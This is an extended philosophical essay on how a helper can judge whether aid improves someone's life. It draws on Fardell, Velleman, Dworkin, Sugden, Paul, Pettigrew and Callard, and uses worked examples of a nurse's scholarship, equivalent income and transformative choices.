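Fardell also argues that some gaps exist because nothing could fill them. Many people have commitments, for example to a vocation, a relationship or a tradition, whose demands they can't escape just by deciding to. Someone who has chosen a career but could happily drop it doesn't have a commitment in this sense. Fardell holds that no amount of ordinary goods, such as simple pleasures, can take priority over what a commitment demands, and that fulfilling one commitment can't make up for failing another, because there is no further thing that both supply. A life can still be quite good when some of its commitments go unfulfilled, and failure in one doesn't reduce the value of success in another.

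A person whose commitments conflict can look for a way to meet them all. Fardell gives the example of someone drawn to both medicine and science who realises that what really matters to them is helping people and doing research. They might do both by becoming an immunologist. Likewise, the nurse might ask for a hospital placement near home, or her father might be willing to move. A helper who only scored the two courses would miss these possibilities. If there is no such solution, the nurse will suffer a loss that nothing can make up for, and the theory gives her little help deciding which loss to accept.

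If commitments come first, more options can be ranked. Someone with ten goals, two of them commitments, can compare her options on those two first. If the ratings on each goal are independent, this ranks half of all pairs of options, compared with one in 512 when one option must be better on all ten goals. But it also means that the smallest gain for a commitment outweighs any gain in ordinary goods.

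Fardell takes seriously an objection about risk. People drive to restaurants although they might die on the way and fail all their commitments, and this seems rational. If no amount of pleasure can outweigh a commitment, it is hard to see how a dinner could justify even a tiny risk to every commitment. Fardell leaves a full reply for later work, but intends to argue that when such risks are justified, people take them for the sake of other needs. This is plausible for the drive to a midwifery course. It applies to the restaurant trip only if some amount of simple pleasure is itself a need. Fardell thinks this is possible, but it would make it harder to say which goods are ordinary.

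A helper can use part of the theory without accepting all of it. She can ask which of the nurse's goals are commitments and report on those separately, without claiming that nothing could outweigh them.

### Do good years add up to a good life?

Even with exact weights, the helper would have a score only for one moment or one year. To judge the nurse's three years of training, or her whole life, the helper would have to combine many scores. The simplest way is to add them, as health economists do with quality-adjusted life years. The American philosopher David Velleman (1991) argues in *Well-Being and Time* that this is a mistake, because the value of a life depends on how its events are related as well as on how good each moment is.

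Velleman compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, improves after years of struggle, and ends with success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins blissfully and declines through a series of disasters into a miserable old age. We can suppose that each moment in one life matches an equally good moment in the other, so the totals are the same. Velleman thinks most people would still consider the improving life better. He adds that if moments simply added up, a happy childhood would put someone permanently ahead. After a few chapters of a biography, a reader could say that its subject was "already fifteen years to the good", but nobody thinks about biographies that way.

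Slote had suggested roughly that later years count for more, using the example of two politicians. One reaches office after a long time without power, and the other succeeds young and then loses power for good. Velleman replies that a politician who could have ten successful years in either his thirties or his fifties, and knew nothing else about his life, would probably not mind which. He would mind whether the success followed a long struggle or came just before a decline. It would also matter whether his efforts brought about the good years that followed. If he won the lottery and retired instead of winning an election, he might be just as well off from day to day, but his earlier efforts would have been unnecessary.

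Velleman also describes two versions of a marriage. In one, ten unhappy years end in divorce, followed by a happy marriage to someone else. In the other, the same ten years lead to happiness with the same partner. Every day is equally good in both versions, but he thinks the life with one marriage is better if the person sees the bad years as the foundation of the later happiness. A desire theorist could say that this life is better only because it satisfies the original desire for the marriage to work. So Velleman supposes that the person had an equally strong desire to start again with someone else, but never acted on it. Each version then satisfies one old desire and frustrates the other. He still prefers the version in which the person's efforts are rewarded.

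Velleman's explanation is that when people judge how well someone is doing at a given moment, they ignore how earlier and later events affect that moment's value, so there is no reason to expect the judgments to add up. He compares this to working out how unusual somebody is. Red hair and a hot temper may each be rare, but if they tend to go together, a person with both is not doubly unusual. Velleman still thinks moments matter alongside the whole life, because people live through their moments as well as having a life, and so have an interest in each. But he thinks that some losses in the shape of a life can't be offset by any number of good moments. A person who has found weights for all her goals may therefore still have no way to weigh a good year against a good life.

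These examples don't quite prove that wellbeing isn't additive. Velleman says that even people who don't prefer the improving life should admit that the preference is reasonable, which it couldn't be if wellbeing were additive. But someone who thinks wellbeing is additive could understand the preference and still think it is a mistake. The marriage example also depends on how the person regards the bad years. People can describe almost any wasted decade as a foundation for what came later, and it would be odd if the description alone improved their lives.

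The lottery example is stronger because it depends on what actually happened. It also supports the plan theorist's view, since it suggests that achieving an ambition one has worked for is worth more than an equally pleasant windfall. So the helper shouldn't rely on an average of the nurse's yearly ratings, because three hard years that end with her qualifying could have the same ratings, until the last week, as three that end in failure.

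### Modest plans and grand ones

Two people differ in their goals as well as in the weights they give them, so a helper comparing them could try asking how successful each is by their own standards. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin examined this idea in *What is Equality?* (1981), when he asked whether a fair society would make people equally successful. He distinguishes relative success, how far someone has met the goals they set themselves, from overall success, how valuable their life is as a whole. Someone who would make a brilliant lawyer but only a good artist may choose art because he thinks it matters more. He then expects less relative success but more overall success.

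Relative success is easier to achieve with a modest plan. Dworkin imagines a person with limited talents who chooses a limited life because succeeding at something is important to him. Another person chooses almost impossible goals because he values the challenge. A society that tried to make them equally successful would presumably have to give much more to the second person. Dworkin objects that people don't all care equally about relative success, so making them equal in it could leave them unequal in things they value more.

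A helper who judged her own work by her clients' relative success would look best if she chose clients with easy goals or persuaded the others to aim lower. To correct for difficulty, she would need a standard for it that doesn't come from anybody's plan.

Overall success avoids this problem but has another. Dworkin describes Jack and Jill, who have the same resources, similar health, equally successful careers and about the same enjoyment from day to day. Jack thinks any ordinary life full of projects is valuable. Jill has been reading Nietzsche and thinks most lives, including her own, amount to very little. If each rated their own life, Jack's score would be high and Jill's low, but only because they hold different beliefs about what makes a life valuable. Dworkin sees no reason here to take money from Jack and give it to Jill.

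Asking Jack and Jill to compare their lives with the best life they can imagine doesn't help. Jack may believe that with unlimited resources he could explain the origin of the universe, while Jill has no such dream. He would then say he was further from his ideal than she was from hers, and the money would have to go to him.

Dworkin concludes that we should compare how much each person can reasonably regret. People can reasonably regret not having a normal lifespan, but not that they won't live as long as Methuselah. Similarly, they can reasonably regret not having a fair share of resources, but not that they didn't have more than that. So we need to know what a fair share is before we can compare their regrets, which means we can't define it as whatever share makes people equally successful. If we did, Jack could only find out whether it was reasonable to regret not having another million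 by working out how much other people would then reasonably regret not having. That would depend on yet another distribution, and so on without end.

This is a serious problem for a theory of fairness, but less so for a helper, who can take her view of fair shares from elsewhere. On almost any view, the brick carrier was owed some schooling and a chance at the skilled work, so she can reasonably regret a great deal, even if she doesn't. The nurse can reasonably regret that the only course is four hundred miles away if people are entitled to a closer one; otherwise the distance is just bad luck.

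### Equivalent income

Some economists have developed a way of comparing people that uses each person's own priorities without using a success score. Fleurbaey (2008), in *Willingness-to-pay and the equivalence approach*, describes it as adjusting people's ordinary income by what they would be willing to pay for other things. One first chooses a reference level for everything that matters besides money, such as normal health. A person's equivalent income is the income that, with everything else at the reference level, would be exactly as good for her as her actual situation:

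equivalent income = actual income − what she would pay to reach the reference level

Suppose Ann is a mountain guide who earns £30,000 a year and Bob is a novelist who earns £25,000. They have equally stiff knees. Ann would give up £12,000 a year to have normal knees, because she can no longer lead the climbs she loves. Bob would give up only £3,000.

Ann: £30,000 − £12,000 = £18,000

Bob: £25,000 − £3,000 = £22,000

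By this measure Bob is better off, although he earns less and his knees are no better. A cure would be worth £12,000 a year to Ann and £3,000 to Bob. London and Heidari's model doesn't allow this kind of comparison. The comparison needs some care when two people's incomes are very different, because a rich person may offer more than a poor one for something he cares about less.

Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2013), in *Inequality, income, and well-being*, say that the preferences used to calculate equivalent income should be people's well-informed and considered ideas of a good life, so they are close to considered values. Equivalent income doesn't measure how satisfied people are. Some people who lose a limb return to a good level of satisfaction but would still much prefer not to be disabled. Equivalent income would include their loss, most of which a satisfaction survey would miss.

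The method breaks a rule that sounds hard to deny, namely that a person who has at least as much of everything as someone else, and more of something, is better off. Decancq and colleagues show that this rule conflicts with even a weak respect for people's preferences. Suppose that Ann cares mostly about health and Bob mostly about money, and rate their possible situations for money and health in that order. Consider four comparisons:

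- Ann at (2, 5) is better off than Ann at (6, 3), because she prefers it.
- Ann at (6, 3) is better off than Bob at (5, 2), because she has more of both.
- Bob at (5, 2) is better off than Bob at (3, 6), because he prefers it.
- Bob at (3, 6) is better off than Ann at (2, 5), because he has more of both.

These lead in a circle, so at least one of them must be given up. Someone who believes in life plans should give up the rule, while a believer in a fixed list of goods will probably give up the preferences instead. London and Heidari avoid the conflict because they use dominance only to compare one person's options by her own ratings. But a helper who uses dominance on a common list to compare two people can't also claim to respect both their plans.

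The main objection to equivalent income is that the result depends on the reference level. If the reference were stiff knees instead of normal ones, neither Ann nor Bob would have to pay anything to reach it. Their equivalent incomes would be £30,000 and £25,000, and Ann would be better off. Some economists concluded that the method was arbitrary, and it fell out of favour.

Decancq and colleagues reply that we should choose a reference level at which we are content to compare people by income alone. Normal health is a natural choice. If Ann and Bob both had healthy knees, it would seem strange to call Bob better off than a richer Ann just because he cares less about his health. This is a good answer for health, but there isn't always a normal level for other goods. They suggest that the normal number of working hours could vary from person to person, and admit that any choice is rather ad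 hoc for goods with no upper limit.

Many goals in a life plan have no normal level. In a story of Sen's, a millionaire complains that he has a very low standard of living because nobody likes his poems. If poets normally have few readers, he loses nothing, and his equivalent income is the same as his actual income. If poets are normally widely admired, he might pay a fortune to reach that level, and his equivalent income would then be low. The reference level therefore has to play the same role as reasonable regret does for Dworkin. The helper has to decide what people can fairly expect before she can compare their lives, and that is hard to decide for the man who counts blades of grass.

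People also disagree about what makes life worth living. Fleurbaey and Ponthiere (2022), in *Measuring Well-Being and Lives Worth Living*, point out that equivalent income can rank someone whose life is not worth living above someone whose life is. Suppose that with normal knees Ann would find life worth living on anything over £10,000 a year, but Bob would need £25,000. Bob's equivalent income of £22,000 is higher than Ann's but below his own threshold. They propose subtracting each person's threshold from their equivalent income, which gives Ann £8,000 and Bob minus £3,000. This makes sense if Bob finds his life unbearable. But if he merely has very high standards, he resembles Jill, and the correction counts him as worse off because of what he believes about life.

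Researchers also have to find out what people would pay. Decancq and colleagues discuss three methods. Researchers can infer it from people's choices, but people can't buy health directly, and they make mistakes when they choose. They can ask people directly, as a survey on income and health in Marseilles did, though economists disagree sharply about whether the answers mean anything. Or they can use surveys of life satisfaction to estimate how much extra income would make up for poor health. In two studies that did this, the equivalent incomes ranked people quite differently from their satisfaction scores.

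People who can't name one figure can give a range. If Ann would pay between £10,000 and £14,000, her equivalent income is between £16,000 and £20,000. If Bob would pay between £2,000 and £4,000, his is between £21,000 and £23,000. He is still better off, because his lowest figure is above her highest. If the ranges overlapped, this test could not rank them. If climbing is a commitment in Fardell's sense, Ann may reject the question, because no income could replace climbing.

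Equivalent income can also miss an adaptive preference. A woman who has got used to back pain but would still pay a lot to be rid of it has a low equivalent income, which is the right result. But if the brick carrier has never wanted to read, her illiteracy won't lower her equivalent income. If the kiln doubled her pay, the method would show a large improvement and wouldn't reflect that she couldn't read her payslip.

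## Judging help by the options opened or by the life led

Doubling the brick carrier's pay would give her new options, such as eating better, saving, or paying someone to teach her to read. Whether it changed her life would depend on which of these she took up, if any. London and Heidari write of "a life plan whose enactment constitutes the good life for the individual", so on the plan view what matters is how she goes on to live. But their definitions of help cover only the options she has before she chooses, so the pay rise could be a meaningful benefit even if she went on living exactly as before.

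### Why a helper might stop at the options

One reason to judge help only by the options it opens is respect for the person choosing among them. Suppose the nurse's father falls ill in her second year and she leaves the course to look after him. A charity that judged its scholarships by how many midwives they produced would record a failure and have a reason to press her to stay. It could let her go with a clear conscience if it instead judged them by what they made possible, since she was able to train and decided by her own priorities that her father came first.

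Another reason is that people are responsible for what they do with their options. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, the economist Robert Sugden describes a "responsible agent" who regards whatever preferences she acts on in the future as her own, even if she can't foresee them and wouldn't choose them now. She doesn't owe other people an explanation of her private choices, and she doesn't complain to them about the outcomes. A nurse who thought like this wouldn't blame the charity for a course she gave up. Sugden concedes that he may have presented this ideal too uncritically.

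Sen's contrast between fasting and starving also supports judging help by the options it opens. For Sen, the option to eat is part of what a woman is doing when she eats nothing on a religious fast day, because she is fasting only if she could have eaten. If somebody emptied her larder, she would eat no less than before, but she would no longer be fasting.

Sen's contrast between fasting and starving is a good argument against judging lives by food intake, but it doesn't show that an option is worth anything to someone whose plan it doesn't affect. A helper who knew people's plans could tell a fasting woman from a starving one by how they were living, since the first is living by her faith and the second is just going hungry.

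### Options that stay unused

Some options improve a life even if they are never used. A woman who knows she could afford to leave her job may bargain harder and sleep better. But if wellbeing consists in enacting a life plan, it is hard to see how a scholarship makes the nurse better off when she never takes it up and having it doesn't change how she lives in the meantime.

Often a person doesn't use an option because she can't recognise it or can't bring herself to take it. London and Heidari's model can deal with some of these cases because it treats information as a resource, so a scholarship that nobody told her about was never really accessible. It could also treat courage as a personal characteristic, so that a nurse too frightened to apply lacks the option as much as one who can't pay the fees. But it is hard to know where to stop, because almost anything that keeps a person from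 acting, including laziness or a quarrel on the morning of the interview, could count as a missing capability. If everything of this kind counted, people would have only the options they took, and judging by options would be the same as judging by results.

We can sensibly count something as an obstacle, rather than a preference, if the person herself would like to be rid of it. The nurse's fear is an obstacle because she would like to be less frightened. The man who leaves his newspaper unopened because he prefers the radio doesn't wish he preferred newspapers, so his preference isn't an obstacle. This test works less well for the brick carrier, because her circumstances have shaped what she would like to be rid of.

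A helper who looks only at options will also undervalue help with actually doing things. Suppose the writer asks a friend to take away her television until the novel is finished. She could already have spent every evening writing, so the friend has removed an option and added none. Unless her weakness for television counts as a missing capability, London and Heidari's formula implies that the friend hasn't helped, even though taking the television away may be what gets the book written.

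Sugden's formal theory likewise gives no value to opportunities to restrict one's later opportunities. He accepts that some people want such restrictions, for example to resist addictive products, but thinks these cases are exceptional. He adds that a market that sells people ways to bind themselves will also sell them ways to escape. He may be right about most shopping, but people with long projects often ask for deadlines.

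London and Heidari themselves describe a case in which the helper settles the result. Two friends are talking on a subway platform, and one of them, who means to go uptown, absent-mindedly steps onto the downtown train. The other drags him off by the hand. London and Heidari call this justified paternalism, and count it as assistance. They require four things:

1. The rescuer knows what his friend would choose if he were well informed and thinking clearly.
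2. The friend is ignorant of some fact that would change his choice.
3. There is no way to tell him in time.
4. The means are proportionate, which rules out injuring him or stopping the whole train.

The friend has been helped because he can now get to where he was going, and it would be strange to say the rescuer should only have given him more options.

A helper can use both standards for different purposes. She can judge her offer by the options it opened, and she needn't count it as a failure if the nurse had good reasons to refuse. To find out whether the nurse is better off, she has to look at how the nurse is living. Results can also reveal a problem with the options. If a charity offers scholarships to fifty people and only three accept, it should suspect that many of the others couldn't really use them, and ask why.

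### Options that nobody has thought of

Judging help by the options it opens requires saying what those options are. The simplest measure counts them, but by that measure twenty brands of pencil would add more to a person's life than one university course. In the late 1990s, Sugden proposed in *Measuring Opportunity* to measure instead how much opportunity a person has to satisfy preferences in general, not just those she actually has.

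Sugden later concluded that nobody could measure the value of opportunity. In *Opportunity as a space for individuality* (2003), he argued that opportunity matters because it gives people room to develop as individuals, including by living in ways nobody has tried before. A measure would have to start from a list of possible lives, or of the preferences people might have, and no list can include what nobody has thought of yet. Alice Guy, who was born near Paris in 1873, became one of the first film directors, a career nobody could have listed among her options when she was a child.

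London and Heidari cite Sugden's article as a reason not to define freedom directly as the set of everything a person can do and be. But their definitions still select from a space of "all imaginable" combinations of functionings that are relevant to some plausible plan. Directing films would not have been in that space in 1873. A helper who wants to confirm that a person has lost none of her maximal options can check only the options the helper can list.

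This hardly matters for many kinds of help. The nurse needs a course near her father, and a helper can find out whether one exists. It matters more for schools, and for anyone who helps very large numbers of people in the same way, because they could close off new ways of living without anyone noticing.

Sugden also disagrees with Sen about which options count. In *What We Desire, What We Have Reason to Desire*, Sugden (2006) observes that Mill and Sen both think freedom is an important part of wellbeing and that people's desires can adapt to their circumstances. Sen therefore ties a person's wellbeing to her freedom to choose what she has reason to desire. Sugden worries that society or theorists will decide what she has reason to desire, and may restrict her liberty as a result. *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach* replies that this criticism succeeds only on a narrow reading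 of Sen. It adds that Nussbaum, whom Sugden cites as evidence, follows Mill in leaving people free to act on whatever desires they have, provided they don't harm others.

Sugden (2010), in *Opportunity as Mutual Advantage*, proposes that people should be free to make whatever voluntary arrangements they want with one another. Under this standard, which doesn't require a list, someone who thinks of a new way to live can try it if she can find willing partners and pay her way. Sugden treats fairness separately and thinks it is best discussed in terms of real income.

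This standard does identify a wrong at the kiln. If the owner would gladly hire a woman for the skilled work and she would gladly do it, a custom that forbids it blocks an arrangement they both want. But if she agrees to carry bricks for very little because she has no other offer, that arrangement is mutually advantageous too. The standard also helps little in judging whether the nurse sees enough of her father, since nobody buys or sells her visits. Sugden designed his approach for public policy on economic matters, so this limits what a helper can borrow from it more than it shows a fault in the theory.

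### How the person comes to choose

*Taking psychology seriously* calls Sugden's approach a step in the right direction, but argues that opportunity alone doesn't make people feel in control of their actions. They also need "agentic capabilities", such as the ability to reflect on what they want and judge which options would serve it.

Sen had already distinguished the opportunities a person has from the process by which she chooses. She may want to speak for herself at a meeting, for instance, even if someone else would put her case better. Suppose a friend enrols the nurse, without asking, on the course she would have picked. She has the place she wanted without having made the decision herself. If making her own decisions is part of her plan, the friend has advanced one part of the plan and set back another.

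One argument for paying attention to the process is that too many options can overwhelm people. Sugden thinks the evidence for this is weak. In a well-known experiment, shoppers at a supermarket booth were less likely to buy jam when offered twenty-four kinds to taste than when offered six. He replies that later research has not replicated the result, and that Wal-Mart and Amazon have been very successful by offering huge ranges. Their success shows that shoppers like a wide range, though not that they choose well from it. People also choose a career only a few times, and mistakes matter more than they do with jam. If the nurse already has forty courses to compare, an afternoon with someone who knows them would probably help her more than another course to consider.

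### When the helper does it for her

Suppose the writer falls behind, and a friend who has her notes writes the planned novel for her, and it is good. Her plan has not been enacted if her goal was to write a novel, but it has if she only wanted her grandmother's story to appear in print while people who knew her grandmother were still alive.

The philosopher Simon Keller thinks it matters whether people bring about their goals themselves. As Portmore explains in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice* (2007), a goal on this view differs from a mere desire because someone who has a goal intends to act on it. She achieves it only if it comes about at least partly through her own efforts. Portmore imagines someone who starts a company to get rich. It goes bankrupt without making a profit, but then a rich uncle dies and leaves him millions. He is now rich, but he didn't achieve his goal. Keller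 holds that achieving a goal is good for a person in itself, however foolish the goal, and that it is better for her the more productive effort she puts in. On this view, the heir gets all the usual benefits of money but not the added benefit of having achieved his goal.

Bradford (2016) summarises her theory of achievement in *Featured Philosop-her*. She defines an achievement as a difficult process, carried out competently, that culminates in a product. Climbing Everest is an achievement, but taking a helicopter to the top isn't. Tying shoelaces can be an achievement for a man with one arm. Bradford thinks difficulty is valuable because it exercises the will, which she considers a characteristic human capacity. She also argues that people value difficult things for their own sake, citing those who bake bread or brew beer when they could easily buy better.

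Bradford argues that even if effort is valuable, a helper need not do harm by making things easier, because other things matter too and there are usually better achievements to pursue. Washing clothes with a washboard would be an achievement, but it would take time that someone could spend on her career or her family. So a helper should offer to do the nurse's laundry and leave the midwifery to her. Forsberg and Skelton (2019), in *Achievement and Enhancement*, doubt that effort is always valuable. Their example is Tony, who has a headache that makes it harder to work on his paper. The extra effort doesn't seem to give him any reason to refuse a painkiller.

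Portmore thinks a person's sacrifices for a goal matter, rather than how hard she has worked, because success redeems the sacrifices. This view fits the nurse, who gave up many Sundays with her father and would have given them up for nothing if she had failed. But it implies that a writer who loved every hour of her work gains less from finishing, in this one respect, than a writer who gave up a great deal. The helper shouldn't conclude that the nurse needs more to sacrifice.

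On the plan view, doing something oneself matters if it is part of one's plan. *Flourishing* (2004), a blog post that discusses Keller's theory, suggests a way to explain this. People may have a further desire that their other desires come true through their own efforts. If this desire had the right strength, a desire theory would give the same results as Keller's. But the desire can vary from person to person and from goal to goal. The nurse, for example, wants to deliver babies herself, but she also wants her father's roof mended and doesn't care who does it. Keller's theory implies that mending it herself would be good for her in a way that hiring a roofer wouldn't. A plan theorist can say that it would only take up her time, because doing it herself isn't part of her plan.

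A helper can learn what the writer wants by asking whether she would be content if somebody else published the same book, and whether she would be content to write it if nobody ever read it. If she says yes only to the first question, she mainly wants the result, and if she says yes only to the second, she mainly wants to do the writing. Many writers would say no to both, because they want to write a book that people read. A friend can help such a writer find a publisher, but shouldn't write the chapters for her.

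Most help is less drastic than writing the whole book. Forsberg and Skelton discuss when people who use drugs or implants to improve their abilities can still claim their achievements. On the account they borrow from Bradford, success must still take effort, and the person must understand well enough how she is bringing it about. In one of their examples, Peter secretly puts a drug in Larry's tea that makes Larry give to more effective charities. Because Larry doesn't know why his giving has changed, the improvement may not be his achievement. Bill chooses a brain implant for a similar purpose, knows what it does, and still has to work at giving well, so he can claim his better giving as an achievement. By this standard, an editor who explains her changes leaves the novel more the writer's own achievement than one who quietly rewrites the weak chapters.

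Philosophers have had a similar debate about automation at work. *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (2024) replies to John Danaher and Sven Nyholm's worry that automation leaves workers with fewer achievements. It argues that automation can also replace some achievements with others, and that where workers become subservient to AI, the real loss is autonomy. A replacement may still be a loss when judged by a person's own plan. If the friend drafts every chapter and the writer becomes an excellent editor, she has achieved something without writing her novel.

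### What would have happened anyway

Suppose the nurse does qualify. The helper can't tell how much of this was due to the scholarship by comparing the nurse's life before and after, because other things changed too. She needs to compare the nurse's life with the one she would have had without it. Suppose the nurse rates her life for midwifery and for time with her father, in that order:

- Before the scholarship: (3, 7)
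- Three years later, with the scholarship: (8, 5)
- Three years later, if she hadn't had it: (6, 4)

Without the scholarship, she would have borrowed the fees and worked extra shifts to repay them. Compared with three years ago, she has gained 5 points for midwifery and lost 2 for her father, so neither position is better for both goals. Compared with where she would be without the scholarship, she has gained 2 points for midwifery and 1 for her father, so it made her life better for both goals. If she would have done just as well with a loan, the same comparison would show that the scholarship only appeared to help.

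Nobody can observe the third pair of ratings, but a charity with many applicants can estimate the average effect if it awards scholarships by lottery and compares winners with losers. Suppose 80 of 100 winners qualify as midwives, compared with 60 of 100 losers. If the groups are otherwise alike, the scholarships produced 20 extra midwives per 100 winners.

Between 20 and 40 of the 80 successful winners owe their success to the scholarship. The number is 20 if the scholarship never prevented anyone from qualifying. But it might have taken some people away from families whose support they needed. If it stopped 10 people who would otherwise have qualified, it must have made the difference for 30 others to produce a net gain of 20. The number can't be higher than 40, because only 40 of the 100 winners would have failed without the scholarship. So the chance that a successful winner owes her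 success to it is between a quarter and a half, and the charity can't tell from these totals which winners do.

A friend who helps one person can't hold a lottery, but she can find out whether the nurse had already applied for a loan, what the nurse planned to do if she didn't get the scholarship, and how similar colleagues got on without one. The nurse's own opinion is useful too, though she can't know from experience how her life would have gone without the scholarship.

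Luck makes it even harder to learn from results. Portmore calls Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin a windfall, because it came only after mould contaminated his bacterial cultures. Bradford counts the development of penicillin as an achievement, since competent work can deserve credit even when luck plays a large part. Both can be right, because finding the mould was only the start of developing a medicine. A helper can be lucky in the same way. Suppose the city course closes after a month, but on the train there the nurse meets a midwife who offers her a training post near her father. The scholarship made the difference, since she wouldn't have been on the train without it, but the charity has no reason to expect the next scholarship to work out so well.

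When several people help, their separate contributions may add up to more than their combined effect. Suppose the nurse could qualify as a midwife only if she had the scholarship and her sister looked after their father. She would have failed if either had been missing, so each made the whole difference. If the charity and the sister each count one extra midwife, they will count two in total, although only one qualified.

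Forsberg and Skelton discuss a swimmer with engineered fins and flippers, whose speed depends on both her own efforts and the designers' work. They suggest that the achievement may belong to the whole group if no one person understands enough of the process to count as having achieved it. The nurse and her sister could likewise share the credit with the charity. But the charity can't decide whether to fund another scholarship just by knowing that the credit is shared. If a second charity would have paid for the nurse's course anyway, the first charity's payment made no difference to her. It did free the second charity's money for someone else, and the first charity would have to find out who received that money and how they used it to know what good its own money did.

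## Plans that change, are unfinished or are shaped by the helper

Comparing the nurse's ratings before and after the scholarship makes sense only if she wants the same things at both times, and three years of training may change what she wants. Suppose she moved to the city meaning to come home, but by the time she qualifies she hopes to run a maternity ward there and hardly minds being four hundred miles from her father. The scholarship did her some good and some harm if we judge it by the plan she had when she applied, but almost only good if we judge it by her new plan. London and Heidari's model can't settle which plan to use, because it keeps a person's values fixed.

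### Choices that change the chooser

A transformative choice changes what the chooser values, in ways she can't fully foresee. Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that having a first child is usually like this, and that people therefore can't rationally decide whether to have one by imagining what it would be like.

Paul starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows all the science of colour, but when she leaves the room and sees red, she learns what seeing red is like. Until then she can't tell whether she will find it joyful or frightening, so she can't put a value on it. Paul thinks people without children are in the same position about parenthood. To use decision theory, they would have to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability,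 but they don't know the value of being a parent. Having a child may also replace their core preferences, which is the difficulty that changing values raised for Rawls's ideal chooser. Choosing to stay childless because of what parenthood would be like is no more rational than choosing to have a child for that reason.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several replies. Someone who has helped to bring up a much younger sibling already knows something about being a parent. Other people's reports can help too. If everyone who looks into a mystery box enjoys it, it is rational to look, even if nobody can describe what is inside. Paul answers that someone who relies on such reports isn't choosing based on what the experience would be like for her, and that a choice this personal should rest on values she has assigned herself.

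A helper can accept most of this and still be useful. She can tell the nurse how many trainees drop out and arrange for the nurse to watch a week of night shifts, though she can't predict how much the ward will matter to the nurse in three years.

Better forecasts wouldn't always help. In an example from *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018), Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel, and she can foresee that she will regret either choice. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise, so she will think the book is poor and wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had written it.

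### Weighing past, present and future selves

One way to judge help is to ask the person afterwards whether she is glad of it. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for "nudges", which steer people towards an option without removing any others. In their view, a nudge is legitimate if the people nudged would judge themselves better off afterwards, given full information and clear reasoning.

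Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, explains why testing a nudge by whether people later approve of it fails when the nudge changes their values. Suppose a man rates a childless life at 12 and life as a parent at 8. If he adopts a child, he will come to rate parenthood at 128 and a childless life at 4. A government that nudged him into adopting would pass the test, even though he hadn't wanted to adopt and the nudge itself produced his approval.

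Asking him before the nudge as well as after may not be enough. Suppose a woman rates parenthood at 128 and a childless life at 120. If she adopts, she will rate parenthood at 12 and a childless life at 8. She prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, yet by adopting she would exchange a life she now rates at 120 for one she will then rate at 12.

Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves. Each self rates the whole life, and the person should choose by a weighted average of their ratings. If the present self counts three times as much as the future self, the averages are:

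Man: adopting = (3/4 × 8) + (1/4 × 128) = 38; staying childless = 12

Woman: adopting = (3/4 × 128) + (1/4 × 12) = 99; staying childless = 120

So the man should adopt and the woman shouldn't. Pettigrew would allow a nudge only if the averages favour it both before and after the nudge, using the weights the person has at each time. The exact weights hardly matter in these two cases, because the man would have to give his present self about 97% of the weight for staying childless to come out ahead, and the woman would have to give hers about 93% for adopting to come out ahead.

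In closer cases the choice depends entirely on the weights, which leads to the main objection. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, discusses Fernando, who can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that once he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. The formal theory requires only that his weights add up to one, so it can support either choice. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who resemble the present one, which favours the charity. But Burri also imagines Fernanda, who wants portraits now and will prefer charity later, and the same advice would bind her to the portraits. The theory could instead give more weight to morally better values, but then the moral judgment, rather than the theory, would settle the choice. Burri concludes that the theory gives limited practical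 guidance, and doubts that any other decision theory could do much better.

The encyclopedia reports two more objections from Paul. The first is that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves like other people, although the puzzle arises because they are all the same person. The second is that he has to assume different selves' ratings are on the same scale, so that the father's 128 is more than ten times his earlier 12. Economists face the same problem when they compare two people.

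A helper who uses these averages has a further reason to worry. With the weights above, adopting wins as soon as the man's later rating of parenthood is higher than 24. So anyone who could make him enthusiastic enough about something could pass the first half of the test, and his enthusiasm would then satisfy the second half. Pettigrew sees part of this danger. He thinks that if a citizen hasn't yet settled on any weights, the government may nudge her only towards what she would have chosen had she settled them, since otherwise it would be using its power to shape her ends. This rule about who may change people is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the averages.

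### Working towards a value

People often change their values slowly and on purpose, a process the philosopher Agnes Callard calls "aspiration". In her account of becoming a parent, as described in *Aspiration*, Thomason's review of her book, people imagine having children, spend time with other people's children, and make several false starts. Deciding to go ahead is one step in a longer process, whereas much of this discussion makes a transformative choice look like a leap.

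Callard's main example in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) is someone who sets out to appreciate classical music. She can't yet hear what is good about it, so the value she now sees in the music doesn't fully explain why she keeps going to concerts. She also acts because she knows her appreciation is defective and wants to improve it, and Callard calls this kind of reason "proleptic".

Pettigrew's character Giang is an example. He values seriousness in everything and thinks joking is a waste of time, but he would like to value frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does. He probably will if he spends more time with her. A friend who invited him out with Gail would be helping him, because he already wants to change. Someone who judged only by his present values would instead advise him to stay at home with a serious book.

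A helper can therefore ask whether the person was already trying to make the change. If she was, the change is probably her own, though a change she wasn't seeking may also be good. The nurse who joined a choir on a whim and came to love it had never aspired to sing, but nobody would say the choir had harmed her.

It is harder to tell how far an aspirant has progressed. The concert-goer can't judge how much she is still missing. Her teacher can, but he may only have taught her to share his tastes. It would be a good sign if she began to disagree with him and could explain why.

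### When a person can no longer plan

Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, argue that people can be transformed partly because they are vulnerable, dependent and subject to affliction. Dementia is perhaps the hardest case for the plan view, because it can take away a person's ability to have a plan.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real patient with Alzheimer's disease. She read mysteries without keeping her place and painted much the same picture again and again, but a medical student who visited her thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin imagined that years earlier Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she became demented. Suppose she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

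Dworkin gave authority to Margo's earlier plan and thought her doctors should follow the document. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. He argued that although Margo can no longer form critical interests, her life can still go better or worse by the ones she formed earlier.

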